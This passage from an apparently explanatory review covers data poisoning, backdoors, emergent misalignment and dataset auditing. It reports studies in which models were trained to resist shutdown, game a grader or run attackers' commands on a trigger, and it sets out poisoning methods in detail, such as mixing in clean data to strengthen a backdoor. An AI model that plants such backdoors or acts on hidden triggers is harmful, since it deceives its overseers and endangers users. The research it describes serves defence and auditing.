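The evidence doesn't establish that this is a case of harmless examples adding up. The system card refers to "training environments", which usually means tasks where a model acts and receives a score. Anthropic has not published the tasks, the scores or the model's attempts, so nobody outside the company can check whether each item looked harmless. If a simulated negotiation gave high scores for bluffing, for instance, a careful reader could have seen the problem in a single episode. The card also gives no figures for how much the business training contributed, and the two models may differ in other ways that affect honesty.

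The case is still useful evidence that a major developer found an unwanted tendency in a finished model, traced part of it to training that had a legitimate purpose, and had to accept a somewhat less capable model in order to remove it.

### When the examples are visibly bad

Emergent misalignment is the reverse case, in which the examples look bad but do more damage than expected. In the best-known experiment, which Fraser and colleagues recount, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming.

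In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a small set of weights that contributes to this spread. When they set those weights to zero before fine-tuning, the model still learned the narrow bad behaviour but became less misaligned elsewhere. In most cases, zeroing weights identified with one kind of bad data also reduced the spread from another kind. Different kinds of bad example therefore seem to act partly through the same weights, which helps to explain why training on one narrow subject can affect so many others.

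Screening examples one by one has a fair chance of catching such data, but it has to do so before the first model is trained. If the bad examples get through and the model becomes misaligned, its output can pass the misalignment on to a related model, even after a filter has removed every visible sign of it from that output. Deleting the original examples from the next dataset would not prevent this.

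## Why can adding clean data make poisoned data stronger?

In some recent experiments, harmful examples planted in a training set did little until the researchers added clean ones. In others, the amount of clean data made almost no difference to the attack. Both results contradict the assumption that clean examples weaken the effect of poisoned ones. Researchers often made that assumption when they measured attacks by the percentage of the data an attacker controls.

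### Counting documents instead of percentages

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on more text, as is usual. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

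A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. In earlier experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Anthropic, which took part in the study, considers it unlikely that so much poisoned text would ever exist.

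Fine-tuning gave the same result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. How often the trigger worked depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples, but hardly changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

One reason they suggest is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Another is probably that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change what the model does when the trigger appears. Still, when the researchers continued training a poisoned model on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

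Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a more dangerous kind of backdoor can survive it. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that a model working as an agent would run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The backdoor had little visible effect after pretraining, appeared when clean fine-tuning taught the model the format of a conversation, and survived two more stages of clean training. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the more effective of two triggers produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts.

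Clean data can also defeat an attack. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean preference data disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The clean data concerned harmlessness, which the backdoor had damaged, so training on it may have corrected the behaviour directly. Hu and colleagues also used harmlessness preferences, but their backdoor involved running commands, and it was just as strong afterwards.

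### Poison that needs clean data

Nobody had shown that any of these attacks need clean examples to work, but Clarke and colleagues found poisoned data that does need them. The 5,000 number lists described earlier, which came from a model instructed to answer in German, created a backdoor only when mixed with 100,000 ordinary lists. The researchers then looked for the same pattern in three other settings.

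| Experiment | Trigger | What the researchers measured | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | The name Michael | Replies in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names | The name Michael | Replies in a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming the grader | A system prompt asking only for a passing grade | Misaligned replies | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits | A white patch in the corner | Other digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

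The figures in the table are for prompts or pictures with the trigger. The language model in all three text experiments was Qwen3-8B.

### Ruling out longer training

Adding 100,000 examples also makes training longer, and the extra steps might have produced the German replies. To test this, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. It still never answered in German. They also tried 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones, and at most 4.0% of replies were in German. These replies were about as common with unfamiliar names as with Michael.

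Another test kept the training set at 30,000 lists and changed only the proportion of poisoned ones. The German rate was 0% both when all the lists were clean and when all were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. A second set of runs gave only 36.7% at that proportion, so the height of the peak is uncertain, but the rate rose and then fell in both sets.

The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from every example. The rate of German output fell to 0% in all nine settings they tested, including some where it had been above 90% with the names included. The effect therefore requires something that sets the poisoned prompts apart from the clean ones.

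The effect doesn't depend on repeating the data either. Most models trained on each list ten times, but one that trained only once on each of 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists still answered Michael in German 84.0% of the time. The result also holds for Gemma 3 4B, where the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%, and when the trained behavior is a preference for owls rather than answering in a particular language.

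### Bird names, digits and a grading script

The bird-names experiment has no teacher model, so it can show whether the effect occurs without the subliminal learning involved in the number lists. In each poisoned example, Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets an outdated name from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), such as "Arctic Yager". In the clean examples, James or Alice makes the same request and gets a still-current name from the same book.

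Clarke and colleagues then asked the model general questions, such as how many states the US has. After training on 600 poisoned examples, it seldom answered as someone from the 19th century would. When they added 20,000 clean examples to the training set, it did so in 71.9% of replies to Michael and rarely in replies to the other names. With training sets of equal size, which take the same number of steps, the persona again appeared mainly after training on mixtures and hardly at all when every example was poisoned.

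The exact percentages are uncertain because the LLM judge that decided which replies showed the persona was lenient. When a person checked 220 of the replies it had counted, only 55.5% had a coherent 19th-century persona, and many of the others contained only scraps of old-fashioned content. But those scraps also appeared only in replies to Michael, so the link to the trigger is more certain than the strength of the persona.

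In the digit experiment, Clarke and colleagues took a small image classifier that could already read handwriting and fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. No picture of these four digits had both the patch and a wrong label in training. When the researchers added the patch to test pictures of the same four digits, the classifier read 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 to the training set, that share rose to 60.5%.

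Every run had 1,500 training steps, so adding clean pictures reduced the number of times the classifier saw each poisoned picture from about 38 to about 8. The trigger still became six times as effective. Adding 9,000 pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the trigger's success rate to 6.2%. The effect therefore depends on the kind of clean data as well as the amount.

Without the clean pictures, the classifier also read 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had learned from the poisoned data that low digits are sevens, a rule that didn't require the patch and didn't apply to the higher digits. Clean pictures of 0 to 4 contradict that rule, which leaves the patch as the remaining explanation for the label 7.

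The misalignment experiment is closest to real safety work. Developers sometimes have to train on examples of bad behaviour. To limit the damage, they can use inoculation prompting, which puts an instruction asking for that behaviour before each bad example. They hope the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. In this experiment, the poisoned examples show an assistant gaming the criterion for grading its work, under a prompt that makes passing the grading script its only goal. The clean examples are Qwen's own answers to similar tasks under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

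All the training sets had 970 examples. A model trained entirely on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the grading prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model. With 194 poisoned examples and 776 clean ones, the rate was 15.7%. In one of these answers, the model told a relative of a child who might have swallowed a button battery that there was no need to call anyone. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

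This increase is smaller than the others, and the researchers reported each run at the stage of training where its rate was highest. That choice raises the rates a little, since even models trained only on clean examples reached 5.4%, but it can't explain the difference between 6.7% and 15.7%. A new prompt that resembled the grading prompt without mentioning grading also led to misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, so a prompt doesn't have to match the trigger exactly.

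### Task or trigger?

Every prompt in the poisoned data asks for a list of numbers and mentions Michael, so the data doesn't determine which of the two the model will associate with the influence of the German instruction. If the model associates that influence with requests for numbers, the trait doesn't show, because a list of numbers can't be in German and ordinary conversations don't include such requests. If it associates the influence with Michael, the trait appears whenever someone mentions the name.

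Clarke and colleagues suggest that when the data fit a link between the trait and either the task or the trigger, training favours the task. The task shapes the whole prompt and answer, while the trigger is a single word, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change to the weights. Clean lists prevent this because they contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger name as the best explanation for the trait.

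Clarke and colleagues point out a similar effect in psychological research on conditioning. If a light and a tone always appear together before food, an animal that strongly associates the light with food will learn less about the tone. Showing the light without food weakens that association and allows the one between the tone and food to strengthen.

The researchers express their explanation as a ridge regression, a standard method that fits coefficients to data while penalising large ones. Let t be the share of the trait that the model attributes to the task, and g the share that it attributes to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and ignoring random noise, the fit minimises

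n_p · (1 − t − g)² + q · n_c · t² + a · t² + c · g²

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, where t and g should add up to the whole trait. The second is the error on clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait, so any positive t is a mistake. The number q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.

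The last two terms are the penalty, which keeps the model close to its original state. They have the same effect as adding imaginary examples without the trait, where *a* is the number of task examples and *c* is the number of trigger examples. Linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change than linking it to the trigger, so *a* is much smaller than *c*.

At the minimum, a small change in t or g makes no difference to the total, which gives two conditions:

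- (a + q · n_c) · t = c · g
- n_p · (1 − t − g) = c · g

Solving the first for t and the second for 1 − t − g, and adding g, must give 1. Therefore

g + c · g / n_p + c · g / (a + q · n_c) = 1

Clarke and colleagues call the solution for g the transmission, L:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the fraction of the trait that the model shows when an ordinary chat prompt contains the trigger. The term c/n_p is large when there are too few poisoned examples to overcome the penalty on the trigger. The term c/(a + q·n_c) is large when the task is still an easy alternative explanation, and adding clean examples of the same task shrinks this term.

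### Putting numbers into the formula

For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones,

L = 1 / (1 + 1,500/5,000 + 1,500/50) = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

With 100,000 clean examples that match perfectly (q = 1),

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 1,500/100,050) ≈ 1 / 1.315 ≈ 0.76

The poisoned examples are the same in both cases. The table shows where the trait goes as the number of clean examples rises.

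| Clean examples | Attributed to the trigger (L) | Attributed to the task | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Without clean data, the model fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly, but it doesn't tie most of the trait to the trigger, as a backdoor requires. Adding clean data makes the overall fit slightly worse but ties most of the trait to the trigger. The value of 0.76 happens to be close to the measured 72.0%, but this isn't evidence for the formula. The formula's constants are illustrative, and L is a share of the trait's strength, while the experiment counted German replies.

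The formula's general behaviour is more meaningful evidence. If q is 0, clean data has no effect in any amount. In the experiments, replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced no German replies, and such data was no more effective with the bird names. In the grading experiment, where the tasks were more varied, the misalignment rate was 9.7% with the instruction dataset Alpaca as the clean data and 6.0% with school mathematics problems. An ordinary public dataset may therefore supply some contrast by accident if its tasks are close enough to the poisoned ones.

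The formula also implies that L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data there is. That limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.25 for 500. Similarly, with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn any German.

This limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, not on the amount of clean data, which is what Souly and colleagues found. Pretraining data contains a huge amount of ordinary text, much of it similar to a poisoned document apart from the trigger, so the contrast may always be present, and adding more clean text would then change almost nothing. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so this connection between the two results is only a possibility.

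### A small shift inside the model

If the explanation is right, training a model only on poisoned lists should shift it slightly toward German, whether or not the name is present. Clarke and colleagues looked for this shift in the activations of two Qwen students. They first measured how an instruction to answer in German moves the original model's activations. The direction of that movement served as the direction for "German", and its length, 736, as the full effect of the instruction.

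One student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and never answered in German, but its activations still moved 100 units in the German direction for prompts containing the name Michael and 51 units for prompts with other names. The other student trained on 5,000 of the same lists and 100,000 clean ones. Its activations moved 600 units in that direction for Michael and about 29 for other names.

The clean data had therefore turned a weak, general shift into a strong one tied to the name. However, the measurements cover only one student of each kind, and the first student's shift was already twice as large for Michael as for other names, so it was already partly tied to the trigger. The measurements also show that testing a model's answers can miss a change in its activations.

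### Where the formula fails

The formula wrongly predicts that poisoned examples alone will never have much effect, because L stays near 0.03 however many there are. Gemma began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones, and did so every time after training on 200,000. Clean data was necessary only for a certain range of poisoned lists, which for Qwen ran from about 500 to more than 100,000.

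The formula also implies that adding more of both kinds of data always strengthens the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues tested this with number lists from a teacher they had trained to be misaligned only when the user was Michael. With 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, the student gave misaligned answers to Michael 70% of the time. With 150,000 of each, the rate was 26%. The illustrative constants give L = 0.75 for the first mixture and 0.98 for the second, so the formula wrongly predicts a stronger backdoor from the second.

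Dilution eventually weakens the poison. The formula also fails to predict this because it doesn't account for training data being split into batches. With only 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean ones made the German replies rarer once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. Clean data may therefore weaken very rare poison, as people usually expect, but strengthen poison that is somewhat more common.

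The training method matters too. Nearly all the experiments used AdamW, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. With plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights, Gemma never learned to answer in German. Qwen still learned a little of the 19th-century persona from the bird names, but showed it about as often without Michael's name as with it. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that they may have trained these models too little.

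They also found that the effect does not depend on LoRA, although Nief and colleagues had argued that subliminal learning in general does. Full fine-tuning of Gemma produced German replies in all nine runs. In six of those runs, the replies later disappeared completely as training continued, which happened in none of the nine comparable LoRA runs. But the learning rates differed, so the comparison can't show whether full fine-tuning itself makes the backdoor less stable.

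Some poisoned data, such as a dataset of risky financial advice, can make a model misaligned without any clean data for contrast. Adding clean data to that dataset hid the misalignment instead. A model trained on 30,000 clean examples and 6,000 pieces of bad advice marked with an invented tag gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time when the tag was present. Without the tag, it was no worse than the original model. In the digit classifier, clean pictures had both effects in the same run. They removed the error from unpatched low digits and created it on patched high ones.

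All of these results come from small models and from datasets that the researchers built to test the idea. Nobody appears to have found the effect in a developer's real training data, and its size in a model hundreds of times larger is unknown.

### Approving data sources separately

Large training sets usually combine data from many sources, and the natural way to check them is one source at a time. A careful developer might fine-tune a small model on each source and test it. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned and clean lists would both pass this test, and the problem would appear only when someone combined them. The researchers conclude that you can't always tell whether part of a training set is harmless without looking at the rest.

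A trial run on a small sample of the combined data could also miss the problem. In the experiments, the same proportion of poisoned lists sometimes had a strong effect in a large training set and none in a small one. Testing the final model is better, but only if the test includes the trigger, because the German backdoor never appeared on prompts without it.

Clarke and colleagues describe two ways this could happen without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised models, such as one for programming and one for medicine. If the programming model had an unwanted trait, its outputs could act as the poison and the other models' outputs as the clean data. The new model might then show the trait only in programming tasks, where a safety test made up of general conversation would miss it.

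The other possibility involves inoculation prompts. A developer who puts such a prompt before the bad examples, but not before similar good ones, creates the contrast that strengthened the link in the grading experiment. This is partly intended, because it keeps the behaviour out of responses to ordinary prompts. But the model may misbehave more when a user or another program happens to write something similar to the inoculation prompt.

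As a possible defence, the researchers suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source of the data, such as templates or tags naming the model that wrote it, before mixing sources. The model then couldn't tie a trait to those features. The researchers have not tested this, and it would not help when the distinguishing feature is the subject itself, as in the programming example.

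## Can reading a dataset as a whole predict what it will teach?

If checking each source separately can miss a problem, it makes sense to audit the complete dataset before training a model on it, or at least before releasing that model. People and language models can do this by reading the examples. Other methods run the examples through a model and measure what they have in common. Expert readers are poor at predicting the side effects of training, and language models are better but far from reliable. The measurement methods have found traits that no reader could see, though mostly in datasets where researchers had planted a single trait.

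### A test of expert readers

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues collected 6,575 small datasets for *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, each with about 150 prompts and responses. Many read like ordinary instruction data, but each made a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, more likely to show one of eight behaviours. Four of these behaviours are dangerous: encouraging self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user and resisting shutdown. The others are a 19th-century persona, signs of distress, a preference for academia, and support for the Trisolarans, the alien invaders in a science-fiction novel.

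One of the datasets contains everyday questions about things like taco seasoning and explaining addition to a child. After training on it, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home". Of its 80 test answers, 27 encouraged drunk driving at least a little.

Ye and colleagues tested 25 machine-learning researchers on 64 of the datasets, eight for each behaviour, ranging from easy to hard for language models to predict. Each participant read nine datasets. The screen showed ten examples at first, and participants could open the rest, search them and take notes. After at least 45 seconds, a list of the eight behaviours appeared, and participants chose the one they thought training on the data would cause. One of the nine datasets was an attention check that openly showed its behaviour, and Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got it wrong.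 The other 21 made 168 predictions, taking a median of 2.6 minutes per prediction.

Most of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. Ye and colleagues discovered this only after the study, and then decided to accept any behaviour a dataset causes as a correct answer. This raised the score for guessing from one in eight to about a half. The table gives the results under both rules.

| What counts as correct | Guessing | Participants | GPT-5.6 Sol |
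|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the intended behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The participants probably did slightly better than guessing. Under the looser rule, their lead was about 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval about 14 points wide.

The 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is less impressive than it looks, because when the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually chose resisting shutdown, which 43 of the 64 datasets cause. Someone who always gave that answer without reading the data would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the experts. Under the stricter rule, this strategy would do no better than guessing, so the 57% is better evidence that the model could learn something from the data that people missed.

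### Why prediction failed

Participants did worst on the datasets that looked most ordinary. They scored 22 points above chance on the third of datasets that an LLM judge had rated least natural, but only 7 points above chance on the most natural third. They also struggled with many of the same datasets as the language models did. They scored 27 points above chance on datasets where Claude Opus 4.8 had named the behaviour without a list of options, and 8 points above chance where none of its guesses matched. Participants had some sense of how hard the task was, since their confidence rose and fell with their accuracy and they called most of their answers educated guesses.

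A larger language model did not reliably help. Three versions of GPT-5.6 each chose from the eight behaviours, and all three missed the intended behaviour for 20% of the whole collection.

Side effects are hard to predict partly because they are often weak and unstable. Ye and colleagues trained new models on 540 datasets from an extended collection covering 18 behaviours. Only 66% of the datasets caused the intended behaviour strongly enough to pass the test again, and most of those that failed had caused it weakly the first time. Of the datasets that passed, 96% also caused at least one other behaviour, and the average was four. Even a perfect reader couldn't reliably predict an effect that appears in one training run but not in the next.

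Some of the effects may also have little to do with the particular dataset. Fine-tuning on random samples of ordinary instruction data pushed some behaviours above the original threshold. The extended collection therefore uses a stricter rule, which compares each dataset's effects with those seen in 40 models trained on such samples. For resisting shutdown, the researchers think that fine-tuning makes the model more willing to discuss being switched off, instead of giving a stock refusal or disclaimer.

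Ye and colleagues trained five other Qwen and Llama models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets raised the intended behaviour in all five. This consistency should help anyone trying to predict side effects from data alone. The share was 84% for the datasets that language models had predicted correctly, but only 53% for those that all three had missed. The effects of the hardest datasets to predict seem to depend more on the model, so an auditor may need to examine the data together with the model to be trained on it.

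The datasets were small and synthetic, and the tests covered only single replies, so the results may not hold for a developer's real training data.

### False alarms from readers

The study could not measure false alarms because every dataset in it had a side effect, and participants knew this. A real auditor has no list of eight options and must also recognise when nothing is wrong.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a more realistic setup, in which a language model audits each fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score. The auditor can inspect the training data and query the fine-tuned model before release. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack for the auditor to detect. The auditor also gave a high risk score to a harmless dataset about proteins, which it mistook for false medical information.

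A dataset with a backdoor received some of the highest scores. The researchers suspect that the auditor had learned about this kind of attack from published papers on "sleeper agents", so the result may be weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. Running ten audits and giving their reports to a final auditor improved the separation between harmful and harmless jobs by 9%, but required many more model calls.

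### Measuring which way the responses lean

Reading the examples helps little when they contain nothing to notice, as with the number lists in subliminal learning. The examples may still have a slight shared effect on a model's activations, and averaging over thousands of them can separate that effect from the noise. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a method based on this idea in *Persona Vectors* (2025).

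A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) gives the usual way to find one. Researchers prompt the model to answer questions both with the trait and without it, then subtract one average from the other:

v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

The first sum is over D⁺, the responses that show the trait, and the second is over D⁻, the responses that don't. Here h(x) is the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the response.

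To audit a dataset, the auditor has the original model write its own response yᵢ′ to each training prompt xᵢ. The audit score is the average distance between the training response yᵢ and the model's own response along the trait direction:

ΔP = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v/‖v‖

A positive score means that the training responses show more of the trait than the model's own responses would, so training will probably push the model toward the trait. This comparison is needed because some prompts bring out a trait by themselves. The comparison also fits the finding by Fraser and colleagues that fine-tuning Llama on its own answers did far less damage than fine-tuning it on other people's answers.

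Averaging over many examples can make a small difference detectable. Suppose the difference for a single example is 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An auditor could learn almost nothing from one example. Over 10,000 examples, the standard error of the average is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so a score of 0.05 is five standard errors above zero. But this assumes that a harmless dataset would score zero. Responses from another writer usually differ from the model's own in style, and some of that difference may lie along the trait direction. As with counting flags, the auditor has to know what score to expect from harmless data.

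The audit needs no training. The model writes one response to each prompt and processes both that response and the dataset's. The results can then be reused for any number of traits.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which persona vectors gave only a limited signal. The researchers measured two kinds of training text, "instructed-false" and "immersive-false", that were written to implant the same false facts in a model. They used eight trait directions in Qwen3.6-27B and compared the two texts with each other instead of with the model's own responses. The vectors perfectly separated new examples that showed the traits from examples that didn't. On the training texts, the instructed-false version scored higher for sycophancy, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but only the difference in sycophancy held up when the researchers looked at each fact separately. They would not expect the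 same signal from text written in another way.

They also point out that the method measures only traits someone has chosen in advance, which is a more basic limit. A longer list would help, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* covers 53 traits, but no list can include a problem nobody has thought of.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) presents a method for finding the concepts a preference dataset may teach, without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to find medical tokens, breaks the responses down into a large number of concepts. Statistical tests then identify the concepts that differ most between the better and worse responses, and a person decides which of them the model should not learn.

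The researchers applied this to Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, and found that training on it made a model more sycophantic and easier to trick into answering harmful requests. Nobody had designed Dolci to have these effects, which makes it a more realistic test than most. But the method needs two sets of responses to compare, and ordinary fine-tuning data has only one.

### Simulating the effect of training

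*From Data to Behavior* describes a method that imitates training without changing any weights. The original model processes every example in the dataset, and the researchers average its activations at the last token of each one:

h_D = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

They then ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of this average to its activations at every layer while it answers:

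a_new = a + α · h_D

The number α sets the strength of the change. If the answers shift towards pandas, the method predicts that training on the dataset would make the model fonder of pandas.

The researchers tried this on four datasets with hidden preferences. People and language models had removed anything that mentioned the preferred subject. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named that subject.

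| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing in any of the four datasets. The new method's predictions were close for pandas and the UK. For Reagan, it predicted the right direction but greatly underestimated the effect. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the figure collapsed. Fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered the New York figure to 0.8%, so the collapse probably came from fine-tuning in general and not from the hidden preference, but a developer using the method to predict the model's behavior would still have got the wrong answer.

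The method also predicted that fine-tuning on harmless instructions would make the model less safe. For a dataset with no safety-related content, it predicted that the share of unsafe answers would rise from 40.75% to 52.1%. The share actually rose to 44.85%.

Two choices make these results look better than an auditor could expect in practice. The researchers tried several values of α and reported the best result, but an auditor who doesn't know the outcome can't be sure which value is best. When they tested the method on ordinary data, they also counted any change below a threshold as no change. The threshold varied between models and tasks, and the absence of false alarms depends partly on where it was set.

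The method is faster than fine-tuning. For Qwen3-14B, it took about 450 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. For Gemma 3 12B, it was eight to ten times faster. Four examples from the Reagan dataset were enough to predict the direction of the change. But every example in that dataset came from the biased source, and the method has not been tested on mixtures of biased and ordinary data, which are closer to what a developer would have to audit.

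### Recovering a hidden instruction

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts search for an instruction that would have led the original model to write the data. Their method, SALVE, can describe a hidden trait in readable text without a list of traits or test questions.

Let p(y | x, s) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x under the system prompt s. SALVE looks for the system prompt with the lowest loss on the dataset:

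L(s) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, s)

This is the same loss that fine-tuning reduces, but here the weights stay fixed and only the instruction changes. Suppose a copy of the model wrote the responses under a secret instruction s*. With enough data, the loss is

L(s) = H + KL(s*, s)

where H doesn't depend on s. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions under s differ from those under s*. It is never negative, and it is zero when s is the secret instruction, so no other instruction can fit the data better.

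The differences can be tiny for each example, as they were for the biased coins. Imagine that a love of cats raises the probability of the digit 7 at one position in each list from 10% to 12%. The average gain from knowing the instruction is then

0.12 × ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.90) ≈ 0.0021

per list. Over 10,000 lists this adds up to about 21, which corresponds to odds of more than a billion to one in favour of the right instruction.

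The hard part is finding that instruction among all possible texts. SALVE does it in three steps.

1. It trains a "soft prompt", a block of 128 artificial tokens whose numbers can take any value, to make the dataset as likely as possible.
2. It puts the soft prompt in the place of the system prompt and asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which produces ordinary sentences.
3. It builds up the final text one sentence at a time. In each round it generates 64 continuations, measures the loss of each on 256 training examples and keeps the best four.

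Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested this on number lists that Qwen2.5-7B had written under instructions to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One text described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When the researchers used the recovered texts as system prompts, the model named the animal 88% of the time. Compared with Qwen's default prompt, the recovered texts reduced loss about three-quarters as much as the true instruction did.

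An earlier method that also has the model describe a soft prompt in words named the animal in 7 of 20 runs, while seven other methods never named it. In one of those seven, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the dataset, proposed instructions and was shown how well each one fitted. Its best proposal for the cat data described a strict solver of number puzzles, a reasonable summary of what a reader can see.

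### Hidden traits that a model may not learn

Hu, Koyejo and Potts also found that SALVE could name the animal even when ordinary fine-tuning on such lists hardly changed the preferences of the two Llama models they tested. The models did learn the preference when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during training and testing, or trained only the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. A warning that can look like a false alarm under standard training can therefore mean that the trait is present in the data and that the training method determines whether the model picks it up.

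SALVE did better than might be expected on diluted data. The researchers replaced part of each dataset with random numbers or with lists from an unbiased model. As the proportion of biased lists rose, the recovered texts began to name the animal at about the same point as the trained models began to prefer it.

The search was much less reliable when the model that wrote the lists was given a steering vector instead of an instruction. The final text named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, one of the candidate texts named it, but the search selected one that fitted the data better. An instruction can't reproduce every effect of changing a model's activations or weights, so a description in words may leave out the trait that matters.

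The researchers also used SALVE on subsets of a public preference dataset that make models trained on them more sycophantic or misaligned. Another language model read each recovered text and predicted how the trained model would behave. For almost every model they tested, at least one of three runs produced a text that usually led to the right prediction. Random samples of the same data almost always produced generic texts and scores near zero, so there were few false alarms. But the texts can contain invented details. One that revealed sycophancy also mentioned being judgmental about carbs. An auditor who didn't already know about the sycophancy would have to decide which parts to take seriously.

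### What a clean audit leaves open

A SALVE run on 10,000 examples takes about 1.5 hours on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, a model twice the size, took at most 42 minutes in *From Data to Behavior*. The comparison is rough because the datasets and settings differed, but for a small dataset, training a trial model and testing it may take as little computing time as running SALVE. SALVE's advantage is that the auditor doesn't need to know which questions to ask.

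None of these tests included data like Clarke and colleagues' mixture of poisoned and clean number lists, which gave a model a German-language backdoor. Averaging over that mixture would greatly weaken the German signal, and a single instruction would have to describe both the language and the name that triggers it. The tests also covered only traits and behaviours, so they give no evidence about latent facts such as the identity of a coded city.

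In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that planted sentiments usually survived defences that filter or rewrite the training data. They recommend auditing the trained model and examining its internal workings as well.

Even a correct warning about a dataset doesn't identify which examples to remove. *From Data to Behavior* leaves that problem to future work, and attribution methods can address it only after a model has been trained. Bhalla and colleagues instead kept the data and tried to limit what the model learned from it. They planted traits such as overconfidence and formality in 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's training prompts, then tested four ways to suppress each trait during preference training. Inoculation prompting, steering the model's activations and lowering the reward for the trait all worked fairly consistently. Removing individual tokens was less reliable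 for broad traits, which are spread thinly across a whole response.

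## Can an unwanted behaviour be traced to the examples behind it?

When a model misbehaves, its developer may want to find the training examples responsible, remove them and retrain it. Training data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a given behaviour. Researchers have used it to reduce misbehaviour that came from a limited group of bad examples. It has mostly failed for behaviours that many parts of the data reinforce, which more closely resemble the cases where harmless examples add up to harm.

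### Scoring one example

The most direct method is to train the model again without the example and see what changes. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, write this leave-one-out score as

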